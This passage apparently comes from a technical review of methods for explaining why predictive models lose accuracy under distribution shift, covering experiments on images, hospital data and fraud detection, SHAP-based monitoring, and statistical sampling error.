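The second data set, ColoredMNIST, consists of coloured images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, while the colour matches the label in 85 per cent of cases, so colour is a better clue than shape. Zhang and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with GroupDRO, a technique that discourages reliance on such shortcuts, and then changed how often the colour matched the label. This strongly affected the first network's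 accuracy, and the method attributed the effect to P(colour | label). It had little effect on the second network, for which the method attributed almost nothing to colour. However, that network lost a lot of accuracy when the shapes became less reliable.

For the third test, the researchers generated artificial face photographs modelled on the CelebA collection and used a network that classifies gender. Nine attributes, such as glasses, a moustache or lipstick, each had a mechanism they could alter. They changed one to six mechanisms at random, picked the same number of mechanisms with the largest attributions, and checked how many of those had been changed. They repeated this 20 times for each number and kept only the runs where accuracy changed by at least one percentage point.

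| Mechanisms changed | Average accuracy of the method | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The last column is based on the assumption that accuracy means the proportion of picks that were correct. If so, the result for one mechanism is more impressive than the result for six. A perfect score isn't a reasonable target, because some of the altered mechanisms don't affect performance and should be assigned none of the drop.

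A further experiment changed how often men and women wore lipstick and how often smiling people had their mouths open. Accuracy fell by up to 6 per cent, and the method attributed most of this to lipstick. To check this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how useful each attribute would be to the classifier from its correlation with gender, which was −0.84 for lipstick and −0.04 for an open mouth. This makes it credible that lipstick mattered more, but doesn't confirm the exact share of the drop attributed to each change.

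In the main tests on all three data sets, the method used the true causal graph. The results show that mechanism switching can find a known cause when the analyst already knows how the data arise. Its critics consider that assumption unrealistic.

### Older patients in intensive care

Zhang and colleagues then used real hospital records from the eICU database. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwest and applied it to four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between these regions, so they created part of the shift themselves. They sampled 67 per cent of the Midwestern training records, making patients under 63 five times as likely to be selected as older ones. Older patients were then far more common in the South than in the model's training data.

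The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5 per cent, to the age distribution. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model. It performed 10.8 per cent better in the South, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6 per cent. This worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the South alone, for which the researchers limited themselves to 250 patients.

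The experiment shows that mechanism switching detected a real shift and that acting on it helped, but not that 29.5 per cent was the right share. The repair produced a different model, so the 36.6 per cent reduction doesn't measure how much age contributed to the original model's drop. The improvement in predictions is also unsurprising, because the researchers had removed older patients and the repair put some back.

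### Finding the variable that shifted

Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which they changed the distribution of one variable, Z1, and a second variable, Z2, changed only because Z1 influences it. Their method ranked Z1 first. Three alternatives, including a test for differences in means and a version of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, ranked Z2 first. The simulated shift exactly matched the method's hypothesis for Z1, so the simulation shows that the method can recognise a correct hypothesis and reject a wrong one, but not what happens when every hypothesis is wrong.

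Their second simulation shows that knowing what changed may not settle which change matters most. Six variables influence the outcome, and three of their coefficients change:

| Variable | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on B |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Z2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Z3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

No two of the methods Feng and colleagues compared ranked the variables in the same order. A logistic regression put Z2 first because its coefficient had changed the most. Their own method put Z1 first. This could be right partly because the effect of Z1 has reversed, so Z1 now pushes predictions in the wrong direction, whereas Z2 still pushes them in the right one. They also revised the predictions using only each method's top one, two or three variables, and the revisions based on their own ranking performed best. That is evidence that the ranking is useful for repairing the model, but it doesn't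 establish that the method found the true shares.

They also studied a readmission model that a hospital had trained on general patients. Its accuracy was 70 per cent on those patients but 53 per cent on patients with heart failure, and the decomposition attributed the drop mainly to covariate shift. Comparing averages did not show which variables were responsible, because nearly all of them had changed significantly. Their method identified two diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80 per cent of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. However, nobody knew the true cause, and the confidence intervals were too wide to determine which of the two codes mattered more.

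Singh and colleagues used simulations to test whether SHIFT, the method that searches for harmed subgroups, ignores irrelevant changes. In one simulation, the distributions of X1 and X4 both changed, but neither the model nor the outcome depended on X4. SHIFT flagged only X1. Three standard tests for distribution shift flagged both, because they check whether a variable has changed, not whether the change affects the model's errors. In another simulation, the coefficient of X1 fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of X2 from 0.5 to 0.4. SHIFT again flagged only X1, because the effect of X2's change was below the chosen tolerance.

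SHIFT detected a harmful covariate shift in 94 per cent of simulated data sets, compared with 46 per cent for the better of two alternatives, but it identified the members of the affected subgroup with an accuracy of only 42 per cent. For outcome shifts, its detection rate was 56 per cent and its accuracy was 74 per cent.

Its most convincing result comes from a real readmission model, where Singh and colleagues confirmed a suspected data fault and then corrected it. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with limited access to care. The drop was 15.4 per cent in one subgroup, which made up 42 per cent of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading candidate for both covariate and outcome shift. When the same variable appears in both, it can mean that its definition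 has changed, so the researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had counted these visits differently. After they corrected the count, the test for harmful covariate shift was no longer significant, although this doesn't prove that no harm remained.

Without such a check, even closely related methods can point to different causes. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both studied models that predict public health insurance and moved them from Nebraska to Louisiana. Feng and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent, mostly due to outcome shift, with annual income as the leading variable. Singh and colleagues reported an average drop of 13.7 per cent and found that shifts in demographics could explain the declines in subgroups. The two groups used different samples and models, and they also asked different questions. Feng and colleagues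 treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, so their method could not have identified them as the source of the outcome shift.

Singh and colleagues used their diagnosis to update the model only for the affected subgroup and only with respect to demographics. This raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining on everything raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

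### Monitoring by attribution alone

Companies often have to monitor a model before they know the true outcomes. One approach is to compare feature attributions in live data with those in the training data. Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, which closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, compares the rankings of the features by a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = [ Σ a(live feature i) ÷ log2(i + 1) ] ÷ [ Σ a(training feature i) ÷ log2(i + 1) ]

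Here i is a position in the ranking, and a is the training-data score of the feature in that position. Identical rankings give an NDCG of 1, and the service raises an alert below 0.90. Suppose the training scores are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for loan amount and 0.2 for age. If income and loan amount swap places in the live data, the NDCG is 0.715 ÷ 0.789 = 0.91, which triggers no alert. If the order reverses completely, the NDCG is 0.81, which triggers an alert.

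The measure ignores any change that leaves the order of the features intact. If every live score halved, the NDCG would still be 1. Because SHAP doesn't use the label, a shift in the outcome alone can also ruin the model's accuracy without triggering an alert.

Comparing whole distributions of attributions discards less information than comparing rankings. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, describe a framework by Mougan and others that makes this comparison, called "explanation shift". It tests statistically whether SHAP attributions for new predictions are distributed differently from those for predictions on the training data. The test can detect changes in how the model responds to its inputs, but without labels it can't establish whether performance has fallen.

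To test rankings directly, Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on five data sets, added noise to the test inputs, and compared which features had the largest mean absolute SHAP scores before and after. The four cases below show that rankings and performance can change together or separately.

| Data, model and noise | AUC before → after | Features still in the top five | Positions unchanged |
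|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, random forest, Gaussian | 0.8700 → 0.8699 | 5 | 5 |
| Reoffending, random forest, uniform | 0.7080 → 0.7066 | 5 | 3 |
| Synthetic, random forest, Gaussian | 0.9471 → 0.8455 | 5 | 5 |
| Crime rates, boosted trees, uniform | 0.8935 → 0.8140 | 4 | 1 |

In the first row, neither the attributions nor the performance changed. Zafar and colleagues present this as a drift that SHAP failed to detect. The inputs did drift, but an analyst who only cares about performance would have been right to do nothing. The third row shows a real failure, since the AUC fell by about ten points while the top five features stayed in the same order. The paper's text still lists SHAP among the methods that signalled a problem in the synthetic data. The evidence for this is stronger for the boosted trees, whose top five features changed, than for the random forest, where only the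 top ten changed, and only slightly.

A stable feature ranking can also hide a change in which people the model gets wrong. When the researchers shifted age and race in the reoffending data, the false positive rate rose from 38 to 70 per cent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent in the other. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. The ranking did not reveal the change because age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the shift.

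Zafar and colleagues call all of these changes covariate drift. But adding noise to recorded inputs while keeping the same labels also weakens the relation between inputs and labels, so this report would call it partly an outcome shift. They propose combining SHAP with other signals and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. The combined system raised an alarm in all 22 cases they report, including those in which performance had hardly changed. They acknowledge that false alarms are a danger and that more tests are needed in which no alarm is warranted.

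*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, October 2026) found a similar separation with a different kind of attribution. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest, which flags unusual cases without using labels, on the earliest 60 per cent of a collection of card transactions, then applied it to four later periods without retraining it. Between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had changed significantly, but he found no statistically detectable change in the relation between features and fraud.

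Performance fell here too. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, dropped from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last, and the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 46 per cent. Fraud had become slightly rarer, which lowers both measures, but the area for a detector that guessed at random would have fallen by only about 13 per cent. The feature rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods.

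Ozechi also tested whether the highest-ranked features still drove the model's output. He replaced the top five with their typical training values and measured how much the anomaly score changed. This effect shrank by 9.1 per cent over the four periods but remained far larger than for randomly chosen features. The explanations had therefore become slightly less accurate, even though the model hadn't changed. The attributions come from ExIFFI, a method specific to this type of model, so the result doesn't apply directly to Shapley scores. A supervised random forest's performance didn't drop significantly on the same data, which is another sign that a shift in the inputs doesn't determine how much a given model's performance will drop.

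### Sampling error

Differences between two scores are less precise than the scores themselves. If the test sets are independent, the variances add, so with standard errors of 0.01 on each set

standard error of the difference = √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014

A change then has to exceed about 0.028 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 would not be significant. Requiring that the two 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap is a stricter test, because the scores must differ by more than 0.039. If the same people appear in both test sets, their results are probably correlated, and the analyst also has to subtract twice the covariance from the sum of the variances.

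If an analyst tests 30 features whose true scores haven't changed, an average of 1.5 will look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 79 per cent. She can guard against this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 30, but a score then has to change by more than 0.044 to count as significant, so she may miss smaller changes that are real.

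The available methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. SAGE's usual margin of error comes from its random sampling of cases and feature orders. This margin shrinks towards zero as the algorithm runs for longer, even if the test set contains only 200 cases, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary with another 200. The bootstrap that Hué and colleagues suggest for XPER does measure this, but an exact calculation with ten features and 500 resamples would take about 2.6 million comparisons.

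Feng and colleagues provide confidence intervals without a bootstrap. They fit models on one part of the data, evaluate them on another, and correct for the bias that errors in those models would cause. They also widen the intervals because they use only a sample of coalitions. In simulations, the coverage of their 90 per cent intervals approached 90 per cent as the samples grew, but coverage without the correction did not reach 90 per cent. These intervals are for their own decomposition and can't be used unchanged for a difference between two SAGE or XPER scores.

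Mechanism switching can also need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues measured its error in a simulation where the exact shares were −0.064 for P(X) and 0.169 for P(Y | X). With 1,000 cases and the type of classifier they used in their main experiments, the root mean squared errors were about 0.07 and 0.18. Assigning zero to both mechanisms would have given slightly smaller errors. With 50,000 cases, the errors fell to about 0.02 or less for P(X) and 0.04 for P(Y | X). Accuracy will differ in other data, but the eICU estimate for age relied on only 250 patients from the South.
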